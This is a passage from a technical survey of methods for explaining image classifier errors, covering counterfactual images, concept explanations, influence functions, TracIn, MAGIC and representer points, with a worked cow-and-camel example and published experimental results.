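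This method only removes parts of the image, so it cannot put a red square back. It might still change the prediction from "cow" to "sheep" by removing part of the animal, which would be misleading.

An image generator can add features that the misclassified picture lacks. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) add noise to the picture, then use a diffusion model, which turns noise into pictures step by step, to rebuild it while the classifier's gradient steers the result towards the correct class. When they did this for a young bald eagle, the new picture had a white head, which suggested that the classifier missed young eagles because their heads are still dark. They also found that the classifier confused painted wooden spoons with maracas, and closed-toe sandals with running shoes.

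They then collected 50 pictures from the internet for each of these errors. The classifier got 88% of the eagles, 74% of the spoons and 48% of the sandals wrong. After they fine-tuned its last layer on half of the pictures, the error rates on the other half fell by 40%, 32% and 16%. (These are probably percentage points, since they would correspond to exactly 10, 8 and 4 of the 25 test pictures.)

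The method found weaknesses without using any training examples, and fine-tuning on new data reduced them. This is good evidence that the error types were real, but weaker evidence about what caused them, because fine-tuning on young eagles would probably help whether or not they were rare in the original training set.

This method probably wouldn't find the red square. To avoid meaningless changes, it ignores the classifier's gradient wherever that gradient differs too much from what the generator has learned about the class. A generator trained on ordinary pictures hasn't learned to associate sheep with red squares, so this filter would probably remove the change involving the square.

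Concept-based counterfactuals come closest to solving the problem of the missing feature. In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022) start with a bank of 170 concepts, such as snow, stripes, blur and greenness. For each one they take about 100 pictures with the concept and 100 without, and find the direction in the learned features that separates them. Given a misclassified picture with learned features f and correct label y, they look for the amounts w of the concepts C that minimise

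loss(y; f + w·C) + penalties on the size of w

The penalties keep the explanation short. Limits on w prevent the method from adding a concept that is already in the picture, or adding more of a concept than real pictures contain. A large positive amount of snow means the model would have been more likely to classify the picture correctly if the picture had contained snow.

Abid and colleagues trained 20 models on animal pictures in which one class always appeared with a particular object or setting, such as dogs with snow. They explained the models' errors on pictures of that class without that object or setting. On average, the missing concept was among the top three concepts for 95% of the errors, compared with 4% for models trained without the correlation. These errors are of the same kind as the sheep without a square, and the method finds their cause from the model and a single picture.

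This depends on which concepts are in the bank, though, and few people would think to include a red square in the bottom right corner. When the bank lacks the right concept, the method tends to return similar or related ones, so it might return "redness", which would at least be a hint.

An explanation can also refer to the network's parameters. In *Where do Models go Wrong?*, Levin, Shu and colleagues (2022) measure how sensitive the loss on a misclassified picture is to each filter, a small set of weights that detects one pattern across the whole picture. They then look for filters whose sensitivity is unusual compared with their sensitivity on other pictures. Switching off about 30 of these filters corrected 12% of the errors, more than switching off random filters did. Fine-tuning such filters on one misclassified picture also corrected some other pictures with a similar sensitivity profile,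 so the filters seem to be involved in the errors.

Levin and colleagues can also trace the filters back to regions of the picture. For a photograph of a great white shark with a seal and a boat, the network gave "killer whale" a probability of 78% and the correct class 4%. Masking the seal, which the network might seem to have mistaken for a killer whale, lowered the probability of "killer whale" only to 53%. Masking both the seal and the boat lowered it to 24% and raised "great white shark" to 44%, which corrected the error. When they pasted the seal-and-boat region into 40 other shark pictures, the probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by 3.75% on average.

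### Which errors the picture can settle

If the cause is visible and local, changing the picture can establish which part of it caused the error. This works for the shark, for a second object that the model labelled instead of the intended one, and for a fault in how the software prepared the picture. People can often spot a wrong label without any explanation method.

A missing feature is harder to find, but experiments on the picture can still expose it. In a second experiment, Bacha and George put a coloured patch on a varying share of the training pictures of dogs, then added the same patch to test pictures of ships. The more dogs had the patch in training, the more patched ships the network labelled "dog". The network could still recognise dogs without a patch until nearly all the training dogs had one, so a missing feature may cause many errors only when the correlation is very strong.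 Anyone could run the same test on the sheep by adding a red square, but nothing in an ordinary picture of a sheep suggests trying it. They would need to find the square in the training set, have it in their concept bank, or guess.

When a model confuses two similar fox species, a map of the misclassified image will probably highlight the fox whichever species the model chose. A counterfactual may show which detail would have changed the answer, but not whether the model confuses the species because of wrong labels, too few examples or features that cannot separate them. A map also has no particular region to highlight when a pattern is spread over the whole picture, like the traces of image compression in the previous section.

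The shark picture alone cannot show why the boat counted towards "killer whale". To find out, Levin and colleagues looked in ImageNet, where pictures of killer whales often contain man-made structures that look like the boat. Abid and colleagues also examined training data to explain errors by a classifier for skin conditions. In 23 of 24 errors on dark skin for one type of dermatitis, their method identified dark skin as one of the main obstacles to the correct answer. They then counted the training pictures of that condition and found 259 with the lightest skin tones, 137 with intermediate tones and only 24 with dark skin.

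## Influence functions and methods that follow the training run

An influence function uses a single trained model to estimate the result of leave-one-out retraining, but neural networks violate several of the method's assumptions. Later methods avoid some of these by following the training run step by step instead of using only the final parameters.

### Giving one image slightly more weight

Suppose training has found the parameters θ that minimise R(θ), the average loss over n training examples. Deleting an example z is an abrupt change, so the derivation starts by giving z a tiny extra weight ε. The quantity to minimise becomes R(θ) + ε·L(z; θ), where L(z; θ) is the loss on z, and the minimum moves slightly, from θ to θ + Δ.

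The gradient is zero at a minimum, so at the new one

(gradient of R at θ + Δ) + ε × (gradient of L(z) at θ + Δ) = 0

The gradient of R was zero at θ. For a small move it changes in proportion to Δ, and becomes roughly H·Δ. Here H is the Hessian, a table of how fast each component of the gradient changes with each parameter. In the other term, the move makes so little difference that we can use g_z, the gradient of z's loss at the old parameters. This gives

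H·Δ + ε·g_z ≈ 0, and therefore Δ ≈ −ε·H⁻¹·g_z

Multiplying this move by g_test, the gradient of the test image's loss, shows how the test loss responds:

change in test loss ≈ −ε · g_test · H⁻¹ · g_z

Each example already has a weight of 1/n in the average, so deleting z means setting ε to −1/n:

influence of z ≈ (1/n) · g_test · H⁻¹ · g_z

As with leave-one-out retraining, a positive number means that the example is helpful.

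The gradient g_z in this formula is large for examples that the model fits badly, so unusual or mislabelled images tend to have more influence. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ measures what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training examples. It makes the estimated parameter change small in directions that would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training set.

### How many cows on sand?

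The cow-and-camel model has only two weights, so we can compare the estimate with an exact answer. Take 1,000 training images in which the background matches the label 90% of the time. The model gives a cow on sand a score of −0.102, which makes it a camel. The Hessian and its inverse, with rows separated by semicolons, are

H = (1.0, 0.8; 0.8, 2.5) and H⁻¹ = (1.34, −0.43; −0.43, 0.54)

If we add one more cow on sand to the training set, its gradient is 2 × (score − label) × features, which is 2 × (−1.102) × (0.5, −1) = (−1.10, 2.20). With ε = 1/1000, the formula gives a shape weight that is 0.0024 higher and a background weight that is 0.0017 lower, which raises the test cow's score by about 0.0029.

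Adding one more cow on grass has a much smaller effect, because the model already fits such cows fairly well. Both weights go up slightly, the background weight more than the shape weight, and the test score falls by about 0.0001.

A training image of a camel on grass helps the classifier recognize a cow on sand exactly as much as a training image of a cow on sand does. The camel image's features and label all have the opposite sign from the cow image's, so the two images produce the same gradient. The most helpful training images for a cow on sand therefore include some that show neither a cow nor sand.

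The score has to rise by 0.102 to correct the error. At 0.0029 per image, that takes 36 more cows on sand. But if we actually add them and refit the model, keeping the total penalty on the weights fixed, it takes 40. (It takes 44 if the penalty grows with the number of images.)

The estimate is too low because it assumes that each added cow image raises the score as much as the first. The model fits cows on sand better after each addition, so the next image has a smaller gradient. Each image also adds to the Hessian, so a gradient of the same size moves the weights less. The fortieth image raises the score by only 0.0024.

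The estimate can be badly wrong for larger changes. The training set has 900 images whose background matches the label, and each lowers the test score by about 0.0001. Adding up these effects suggests that deleting all 900 would raise the score to −0.014, so the model would still label the cow a camel. Refitting on the remaining 100 images gives a score of +0.33. The 900 images make the background useful to the model, but each has a tiny influence score. The 100 exceptions, which all reduce the error, rank highest.

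### From two weights to millions

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so nobody computes it in full. The usual approach is to find the single vector v = H⁻¹·g_test using products of the Hessian with other vectors. Each of these products takes about as much computation as a gradient and doesn't require the full Hessian. The score of each training image is then the dot product of v and that image's gradient, divided by n.

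Koh and Liang used two ways of finding v. Conjugate gradient searches for the v that minimises ½·v·H·v − g_test·v, which is the v that satisfies H·v = g_test. Each step goes through all the training data. The other method, later known as LiSSA, repeats the update

new v = g_test + v − H_sample·v

where H_sample comes from one randomly chosen training example. On average, v stops changing when H·v equals g_test. Koh and Liang ran 5,000 of these steps ten times and averaged the results. They got accurate estimates without even looking at every one of their 55,000 training images.

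Zhu and Cangelosi still consider LiSSA computationally demanding because it often needs thousands of steps. They also describe EK-FAC, which replaces the Hessian with a simpler matrix that is easy to invert. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the matrix from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. It avoids a long iteration, but running it for longer can't reduce the remaining error.

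The inverse causes another problem because the derivation assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction around θ. In a real network, the loss is almost flat in many directions and may curve downwards in some, especially if training stopped early. The standard remedy is damping, which adds a small number λ to every diagonal entry of H. In a direction with curvature 0.0001, the inverse would multiply the gradient by 10,000, but with λ = 0.01 it multiplies it by only 99. Many implementations also replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which leaves out the part of the curvature that can be negative.

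Damping makes the calculation stable but changes the answer, because it is equivalent to adding a penalty on parameter changes that was not used in training.

### What Koh and Liang found

Koh and Liang first checked their estimates on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For a linear classifier, the estimates closely matched leave-one-out retraining on the 500 most influential images. They also tested a convolutional network with only 2,616 parameters, which had not reached a minimum after 500,000 steps. With damping, the correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.86, but they measured the actual changes by continuing from the trained parameters instead of retraining from scratch.

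"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" compared two classifiers that told dogs from fish, each trained on 900 ImageNet pictures per class. One was an Inception network with only its last layer trained for this task. The other was a support vector machine that mostly compared raw pixels. Both correctly classified the same picture of a clownfish.

For the support vector machine, the training images most similar to the test image pixel by pixel had the most influence, and fish mostly helped the prediction while dogs mostly harmed it. For Inception, pixel similarity mattered much less, and some of the most helpful images were dogs. As with the helpful camel on grass, training on an image of another class can help the model place the boundary between classes.

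They also used influence functions to cause errors. The formula can show how to change the pixels of a training image to raise the loss on a chosen test image. For each of 591 test images that Inception had classified correctly, they altered one training image too slightly for people to notice and retrained the last layer. Inception then misclassified 335 of the test images. When they altered ten training images per test image, it misclassified all but one. Ambiguous images, such as one that showed both a dog and a fish, were good targets. A network with more training images would probably be harder to attack this way.

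Koh and Liang (2017) tested whether influence functions can help find wrong labels, using spam email rather than images. They flipped 10% of the training labels, then ranked the emails by self-influence, which is the estimated effect of deleting an email from the training set on the model's loss for that same email. Checking the emails in this order found the wrong labels faster than checking those with the highest training loss first or checking at random.

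Their clearest example of explaining an error used hospital records. They removed most of the children from a training set of diabetic patients, leaving four, three of whom had returned to hospital. The resulting model was wrong about many other children. For one of these errors, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The model's weights alone had not revealed the problem, because 14 other features had larger weights than the feature that marked a patient as a child.

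### Adding up the effects of each step

The influence function depends only on the final parameters. TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, instead adds up the effects of individual training steps. When training takes a step on example z, the parameters move by −(step size)·g_z, so the test loss falls by about (step size)·g_z·g_test, where g_z and g_test are the loss gradients on z and the test example. The TracIn score of z is the sum of these reductions over all the steps that used z.

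Computing this for every step would mean replaying the whole run. In practice, TracIn uses a few checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters that developers often save during training anyway:

TracIn score = sum over checkpoints of (step size) · g_z · g_test

TracIn doesn't need a Hessian. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that its ideal version assumes one image per step, which would be far too slow in practice. For batches of several images, TracIn divides the effect of a step among them according to their gradients. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), using only selected checkpoints may make the scores less accurate.

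In the cow-and-camel model, a cow on grass does most of its harm early in training, while the model is learning to use the background. Before training, when both weights are zero, g_z·g_test is −3 for a cow on grass and 5 for a cow on sand. By the end of training, the products are −0.8 and 6.1. An influence function doesn't capture this early harm because it uses only the final parameters, where it gives a cow on grass about one thirtieth the importance of a cow on sand.

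An influence function estimates what would happen if an image were left out of training, while TracIn divides the total change in test loss during training among the training images. Garima and colleagues point out that this difference matters for near-duplicates. Deleting one of two copies may change almost nothing, but TracIn still gives each copy credit for the training steps that used it. TracIn is therefore attractive for studying errors caused by many similar images, but a high score doesn't mean that deleting the image would change the prediction.

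Garima and colleagues tested TracIn on wrong labels in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. They gave 10% of the pictures the wrong label that a trained model found most plausible, then ranked all the pictures by self-influence. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for the other methods, including influence functions. All of them used only the last layer.

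The choice of checkpoint affected which labelling errors were found. Using an early checkpoint revealed more mislabelled deer and frogs, while using a later one revealed more mislabelled trucks, probably because the network learns different classes at different times.

### Following a change to the end of training

TracIn ignores how later training alters the effect of an earlier update. Suppose training on an image shifts the parameters slightly at step 100. That shift changes the gradient at step 101, and so on through the rest of training. In a direction with curvature σ, each later step multiplies the shift by about 1 − (step size)·σ. If this factor is 0.9, about 0.5% of the shift remains after 50 steps. In a nearly flat direction, where σ is close to 0, almost all of it remains.

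Following this chain exactly normally requires storing the parameters from every step. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), Bae, Lin and colleagues proposed an approximation called SOURCE that avoids this. It divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each one. They used six checkpoints and usually three segments.

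With a single segment of K steps, SOURCE replaces the 1/σ of the inverse Hessian with

(1 − exp(−step size · K · σ)) / σ

In steep directions this is close to 1/σ, as in the influence function. In flat directions it is close to step size × K, because the parameters can move only a limited distance in K steps. The whole curve looks much like 1/(σ + λ) with λ = 1/(step size × K). So besides being a numerical fix, damping roughly accounts for training that stopped before reaching the minimum. For K = 100 steps of size 0.1, the right amount of damping would be λ = 0.1.

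Bae and colleagues tested the methods by retraining networks on random parts of the training data and comparing the results with each method's predictions. SOURCE did best on most tasks. Influence functions did better than TracIn in these tests but worse when the networks were trained for only three passes through the data. SOURCE again did best in that setting. All the methods did much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single example.

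*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact derivative of the test loss with respect to each training example's weight. It treats the entire training run as one long formula with these weights among its inputs, then works backwards from the test loss through every training step, adding up each weight's effect. This requires the same starting parameters and the same order of pictures as in the original run.

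Because MAGIC fixes these details, it estimates how one particular model would have behaved without a given training image, whereas most methods estimate how newly trained models would behave on average. MAGIC's estimate is closer to what someone wants to know about an error the model has already made. A developer who plans to train again with a different random start may care more about the average, and estimating that with MAGIC would require running it on several models.

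Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures and retrained a network without them. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual test losses was 0.96 for MAGIC and about 0.25 for earlier methods. MAGIC's predictions were also the right size, while the earlier methods only roughly ranked the losses. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that a single derivative calculation for a test example gives predictions for every possible subset of the training data.

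| Method | What it needs from the training run | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Final parameters | One inverse-Hessian product per test image and one gradient per training image |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints and their step sizes | One gradient per training image at each checkpoint |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints (typically six) and the step sizes | About as many times the cost of an influence function as there are checkpoints |
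| MAGIC | Starting parameters, order of pictures, and the optimiser's state at each step (saved or recomputed) | Three to five training runs per test image |

MAGIC can take less compute than the common approximations when explaining one error. For a thousand errors, it needs thousands of training runs, while the compute needed for EK-FAC or TRAK (which compares compressed gradients) hardly increases.

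MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a tiny change in an image's weight should roughly double the effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom could often fix this by training for a few hundred steps first and starting the calculation from there, but this leaves out the influence of images during those steps. In the cow-and-camel model, the cows on grass do the most harm during those early steps. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) likewise found that whether MAGIC's scores are valid depends on the training recipe.

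MAGIC computes the derivative exactly, but a derivative gives only a linear estimate of how changing the training data affects the model. Ilyas and Engstrom removed up to 20% of the data in their tests, and MAGIC's predictions got worse as they removed more. If the cow-and-camel model had trained to its minimum, MAGIC would also predict that 36 more cows on sand are enough.

### Are influence functions fragile?

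A neural network's loss is not convex, so it can have many minima. Retraining the network without one of its training images may lead to a different minimum, and a formula based on the curvature around the old minimum cannot predict that.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how well influence functions estimate the actual influence of training examples in neural networks. They started with a tiny network that classified iris flowers from a few measurements, so that they could compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between estimated and actual influence was 0.97 with a penalty on large weights, but 0.508 without it. Widening a network's layer from 8 to 50 units reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also made the estimates worse. Errors in computing the inverse Hessian explained little of the loss of accuracy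 in such small networks.

Basu and colleagues found that on ImageNet even the results of leave-one-out retraining were noisy, so a poor match with those results doesn't show that the estimate is wrong. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) reviewed the experiments and the procedures for checking the estimates.

Bae, Ng and colleagues had already offered a different reading in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). As Zhu and Cangelosi summarise it, the estimates can differ from leave-one-out retraining and still match another quantity, the proximal Bregman response function. Roughly, this function describes how the parameters would move if we removed an example's contribution while keeping the network's parameters, and its outputs on the training data, close to what they are now. On this view,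 the estimates can accurately describe a small adjustment to the existing network. This makes them useful for finding images that support a prediction, but weaker evidence that training without those images would have prevented the error.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that a major source of error in methods that follow the training run is that their formulas assume plain gradient descent. Most modern networks are instead trained with AdamW, which adjusts the step for each parameter using running averages of past gradients, so removing an image also changes the steps the optimiser takes on later images.

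They derived a formula for AdamW and compared it with the usual one. As ground truth, they removed an example from a single training step and repeated the rest of the run. These are the rank correlations for a small convolutional network on MNIST:

| Learning rate (base step size) | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| 0.0001 | 0.122 | 0.511 |
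| 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |

The correct formula improves the scores at every learning rate, but at the highest one they are still almost useless. Most of the remaining error comes from assuming that the effect of each change is linear. This assumption is less accurate for larger steps, and the errors build up over the rest of the run. In the last few steps, the formula ranked the images within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates. These methods are therefore least reliable early in training, where much of the harm may occur.

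Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual size of the error, so people could at least use them to identify which scores not to trust.

Their low correlations do not contradict MAGIC's 0.96. They did not test MAGIC, and removing one image from one step is a much smaller change than removing hundreds of images from the whole run. MAGIC also depends on a suitably smooth training recipe.

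### The same few images for every error

An accurate influence score can still be a poor explanation. A training image with a very large gradient can affect the predictions for almost every test image, so it appears at the top of many rankings regardless of what the test images show.

In their paper *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) listed the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images, using a small network trained on CIFAR-10. The 50,000 entries included only 4,869 different images. Many were outliers or had wrong labels, and the network gave their labels an average probability of only 0.51.

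Their remedy, RelatIF, divides an image's influence by how much the image affects the model as a whole. One version uses the size of the change in parameters:

relative influence = influence of z / length of (H⁻¹·g_z)

One version shows which image would affect the test loss most if every image could move the parameters by the same distance. The other divides by the square root of the image's self-influence, which limits the overall change in the model's losses instead. With either version, the same 50,000 places contained about 26,400 different images, and their average probability was above 0.9.

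In another of their tests, with a linear classifier on MNIST, RelatIF gained specificity while giving up little influence. Deleting the top image from the ordinary ranking raised the test loss by 0.0106 on average, and deleting RelatIF's top image raised it by 0.0084. But deleting the ordinary ranking's image moved the parameters about ten times as far.

RelatIF also helps with the cow-and-camel model. Before the division, a cow on grass has about one thirtieth of the influence of a cow on sand, with the opposite sign. After it, a cow on grass has about half as much influence as a cow on sand, so the influence of the images that make up the misleading pattern is no longer negligible.

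Barshan and colleagues also used RelatIF to explain an error in which the network called a red truck a car. The training images it ranked as most helpful to the answer "car" were red cars of a similar shape and shade. This explanation is plausible and easier to understand than a list of odd images, but only retraining without the red cars would show whether they caused the error.

RelatIF can also hide the cause of an error. If a few mislabelled trucks caused the network to classify trucks as cars, RelatIF would rank those images lower because their overall effect is large. Barshan and colleagues recommend examining both lists when looking for faults in a dataset.

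Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, replace the change in loss with a loss of information. They score a set of training images by how much more uncertain the model would be about the test image without them:

information loss = (uncertainty without the set) − (uncertainty with all the data)

An ordinary network gives a single output for each image, with no measure of its uncertainty. The method therefore approximates the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of possible outputs for each image, and uses the network's gradients to determine which images are similar. Uncertainty here means entropy, which for this model depends only on the variance of the output. If removing a set of images doubled that variance, the information loss would be ½·ln 2, or about 0.35.

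For a single image, the score is similar to RelatIF's, but the difference is clearer for groups. Most methods score a group by adding up its members' scores, which counts near-duplicates several times. Information loss scores the group as a whole, so a second copy of the same picture adds little. Tailor and colleagues report competitive results in several tests, including one that involved finding images planted in the training set to manipulate the model.

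For explaining errors, though, the score has two important limitations. It has no sign, so it doesn't show whether an image pushed the model towards the wrong answer or away from it. Once the network has been trained, the score also doesn't depend on the training labels, so a photograph of a sheep gets the same score whether its label is "sheep" or "dog".

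## Nearest neighbours and representer points

Influence functions and TracIn need a gradient for every training image. A simpler method uses only the learned features. A developer runs every training image through the trained network once and stores each image's features. The explanation of an error is the few training images whose features are closest to those of the misclassified image.

### What closeness shows

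The final layer receives only these features, so two images with identical features always get the same label. If the nearest neighbours of the sheep on a leash are all dogs on leashes, the final layer has little information for telling the sheep from the dogs. But this doesn't show that those photographs caused the error, because some photographs that the network never trained on would be just as close, and they couldn't have had any effect.

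The nearest training images can also fail to include those that caused the error. For example, when the cow-and-camel model is trained on 1,000 images, 90% of which have a matching background, the nearest neighbours of the misclassified cow on sand are the 50 training cows on sand, at a distance of zero. These are correctly labelled and reduce the error. The 450 camels on sand are the next nearest. The 450 cows on grass are further away than all of these, although they also push the model towards using the background.

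The choice of distance matters too. In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) checked how often the top-ranked training image belonged to the class the model had predicted. With learned features, it did about 88% of the time for ordinary (Euclidean) distance and 89% for cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two lists of numbers. The rate was 58% for the dot product, because a training image with very large features gets a high dot product with almost every image. It was 37% for influence functions and 99.6% for the cosine similarity of loss gradients.

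Hanawa and colleagues present this as a test of whether an explanation looks sensible to people. It does not measure how much a training image affected the prediction. For example, a method would fail the test if it ranked the camel on grass from the previous section first for a correctly classified cow, even though that image was helpful.

Two groups have retrained networks to test whether similarity identifies influential training images, with seemingly opposite results. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, trained networks on random parts of the training set and found that feature similarity could not meaningfully predict how the outputs would change. Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, instead removed the training images most similar to a given test image. For 55% of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, removing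 at most 1,280 training images was enough to make newly trained networks misclassify the test image. When they used TRAK rankings from 20 models to choose which images to remove, this fell to 28%. Changing fewer than 30 labels, instead of removing images, was enough for 47% of the test images.

So similar images do matter as a group, although 1,280 is about a quarter of a CIFAR-10 class. But the method is limited as a way to explain errors. It considers only training images from the test image's own class, a restriction that turned out to be critical. It also worked best with features from a separate network trained without labels, so the ranking is the same for every classifier trained on the same data and can't show why one made an error that another avoided. The experiment also removed images to create errors, whereas someone explaining an error would want to know which removals correct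 it.

### Splitting a score among the training images

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, combine similarity with a weight for each training image, in such a way that the results add up exactly to the score of a class. The derivation needs a squared penalty on the final layer's weights W, so that training minimises

average loss over n examples + λ × (sum of the squares of W)

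It also needs training to have reached a stationary point, where the gradient with respect to W is zero. Write f_i for the features of training image i, and d_i for how fast its loss rises with the class score. Then

(1/n) × (d₁·f₁ + d₂·f₂ + …) + 2λ·W = 0

Solving for W gives a weighted sum of the training images' features:

W = α₁·f₁ + α₂·f₂ + …, where α_i = −d_i / (2λn)

The score of a test image is W multiplied by its features, so

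score = sum over training images of α_i × (f_i · f_test)

Each term is one training image's contribution, which Yeh and colleagues call its representer value. The weight α_i is the same for every test image, while the dot product measures how similar the training image is to the test image being explained.

With the usual logarithmic loss, d_i is the probability the model assigns to the class, minus one if the training image has that label. An image labelled "sheep" therefore has a positive weight for "sheep", which is largest when the model fits the image badly. Every other image has a negative weight, which is large in magnitude if the model assigns "sheep" a high probability for that image. In many networks the features can't be negative, so the contributions have the same signs as the weights. Yeh and colleagues call images with positive contributions excitatory and those with negative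 ones inhibitory.

The cow-and-camel model amounts to a final layer with the right kind of penalty, so the formula applies to it directly. These are the contributions to the score of the cow on sand, where a negative score means "camel":

| Training images | Number | Weight | Similarity | Contribution of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 450 | +0.0010 | −0.75 | −0.0007 | −0.33 |
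| Camels on sand | 450 | −0.0010 | +0.75 | −0.0007 | −0.33 |
| Cows on sand | 50 | +0.0044 | +1.25 | +0.0055 | +0.28 |
| Camels on grass | 50 | −0.0044 | −1.25 | +0.0055 | +0.28 |

The totals add up to −0.10, the model's score. The 900 images that follow the pattern account for the wrong answer, which was not apparent from their influence scores in the previous section.

However, an image's contribution is its share of the existing score, which doesn't predict how the score would change without the image. Deleting one image of a cow on sand lowers the score by about 0.0029, roughly half that image's contribution. Subtracting the contributions of all 900 pattern images would leave a score of +0.55, but refitting without them gives +0.33. The model fits the remaining 100 images better without the others, so the weights of those 100 shrink.

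The formula also treats the learned features as fixed, so it leaves out how a training image changed the earlier layers, where Feldman and Zhang found that rare images have most of their effect.

Most existing networks don't meet the conditions exactly, so Yeh and colleagues refit the final layer with the penalty, using the network's own probabilities as targets instead of the labels. On CIFAR-10, the refitted probabilities matched the originals almost perfectly. The refit took about 7 seconds. Scoring all the training images for one test image then took 0.1 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for influence functions.

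### Antelopes labelled as deer

Yeh and colleagues used the method to explain errors by a network trained on photographs of animals. The network misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that most lowered the score for "antelope". All four showed antelopes but were labelled as another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant.

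They think these labels taught the network to lower the score for "antelope" when small antelopes appear with something large. This fits the formula, because an image of antelopes labelled "zebra" has features similar to those of other antelope pictures, and its label counts against "antelope". After the refit, the labels matter only indirectly, through what the original network learned from them. Such incomplete labels are common in ImageNet, and nobody would find them by looking at the misclassified antelopes.

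The network also labelled one of the four training images "deer", so Yeh and colleagues expected to find the same confusion elsewhere in the training set. The network misclassified eight of the set's 863 antelopes, six of them as deer. But this would also happen if the network confused the two animals just because they look alike.

The four images can at most explain why "antelope" scored too low. Their labels should have pushed the network towards "zebra" or "elephant", but it answered "deer". The formula could also help explain the choice of "deer". Subtracting an image's contribution to "antelope" from its contribution to "deer" gives that image's share of the gap between the two scores.

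Yeh and colleagues suggest allowing several labels per image, or removing the confusing images. They don't report retraining the network after either change, so we don't know how many of the 12 errors would have disappeared. Correcting only the four images might not be a fair test, since the paper describes the dataset as full of similar cases. It would also help to know whether the same four images rank as highly for the 166 antelopes that the network classified correctly. If so, their high rank doesn't distinguish the errors from the successes.

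### Sensitivity to the penalty and repeated explanations

Sui, Wu and Sanner, in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation* (2021), applied the original representer point method to a network that told horses from cars. Four different test images from one predicted class got the same three top training images, in the same order, so the explanations described the class more than the individual predictions. This happened because the product of a training image's weight and features, α_i·f_i, is the same for every test image. It varied so much between training images that the small differences between test images of one class hardly affected the ranking.

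Sui and colleagues also varied the penalty while explaining a single test image. None of the three top-ranked training images under the weakest penalty appeared in the top three under any stronger penalty. The penalty also changes the final layer, so the explanation applies to the refitted network, which may differ from the one that made the error.

Their correction avoids the penalty. It starts from the original final-layer weights W, where the average gradient should be close to zero, and takes one small step that raises the loss, to nearby weights W*. If g_i is the loss gradient of training image i at W*, and H is the Hessian there, then

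W ≈ W* − (1/n) × H⁻¹ · (g₁ + g₂ + …)

Multiplying by the test image's features and dividing the W* term equally among the n training images gives each one the contribution

(1/n) × (W* · f_test) − (1/n) × (f_test · H⁻¹ · g_i)

The first part is the same for all training images, so only the second affects the ranking. The inverse Hessian reduces the dominance of images that the model fits badly. In their checks on the same network, different test images now got different explanations, and changing the step size made little difference. When they searched for deliberately wrong labels, the method found about 60 more than the original after checking 40% of the training images.

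The second part is almost an influence function for the final layer, as Sui and colleagues note, so the correction depends on training having nearly converged. W and W* are close together by design, so the second parts add up to almost nothing, and the equal shares make up nearly the whole score. The formula can still rank the images, but it no longer shows how they produced the score, which was the distinctive feature of representer points.

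### Outliers that appear in every explanation

In *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023) show that many attribution methods score a training image by multiplying its global importance, which is the same for every test image, by its local similarity to the test image. They also prove that only methods of this form satisfy a set of natural requirements. All of these methods can therefore return the same training images for many different test images when global importance varies much more than similarity.

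The training images with the greatest global importance often have a wrong label or don't clearly belong to any class. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) calls them class outliers. RelatIF, described in the previous section, ranks these examples lower. Nematov and colleagues object that an outlier may be what explains an unusual test example.

One test of this used a spam filter for text messages, with 110 French messages added to its training set, 88 labelled as spam and 22 as legitimate. The filter's decisions on French test messages were then explained with ordinary influence functions and with RelatIF. Ideally, the training examples supporting "spam" would be French spam, and those opposing it would be the legitimate French messages. Legitimate French messages made up 91% of the opposing examples for ordinary influence functions but only 25% for RelatIF.

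Their own method, AIDE, keeps outliers if they resemble the test example. It first discards training examples with little influence, then chooses a small set that maximises

sum of (0.2 × size of influence + 0.8 × similarity) + 0.5 × diversity of the set

Similarity here is usually the cosine similarity of learned features. AIDE lists supporting and opposing examples separately for each label, so an error in a two-class problem comes with four short lists. For the French messages, the exceptions made up 90% of AIDE's opposing examples. AIDE also did better than ordinary influence functions on two other labelling rules.

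Filtering by similarity makes sense when a few odd labels caused the error, but it may remove the evidence when the cause is a broad pattern. The cows on grass are among the least similar images to a cow on sand, so this formula would rank other images above them.

### Explanations that follow the pixels

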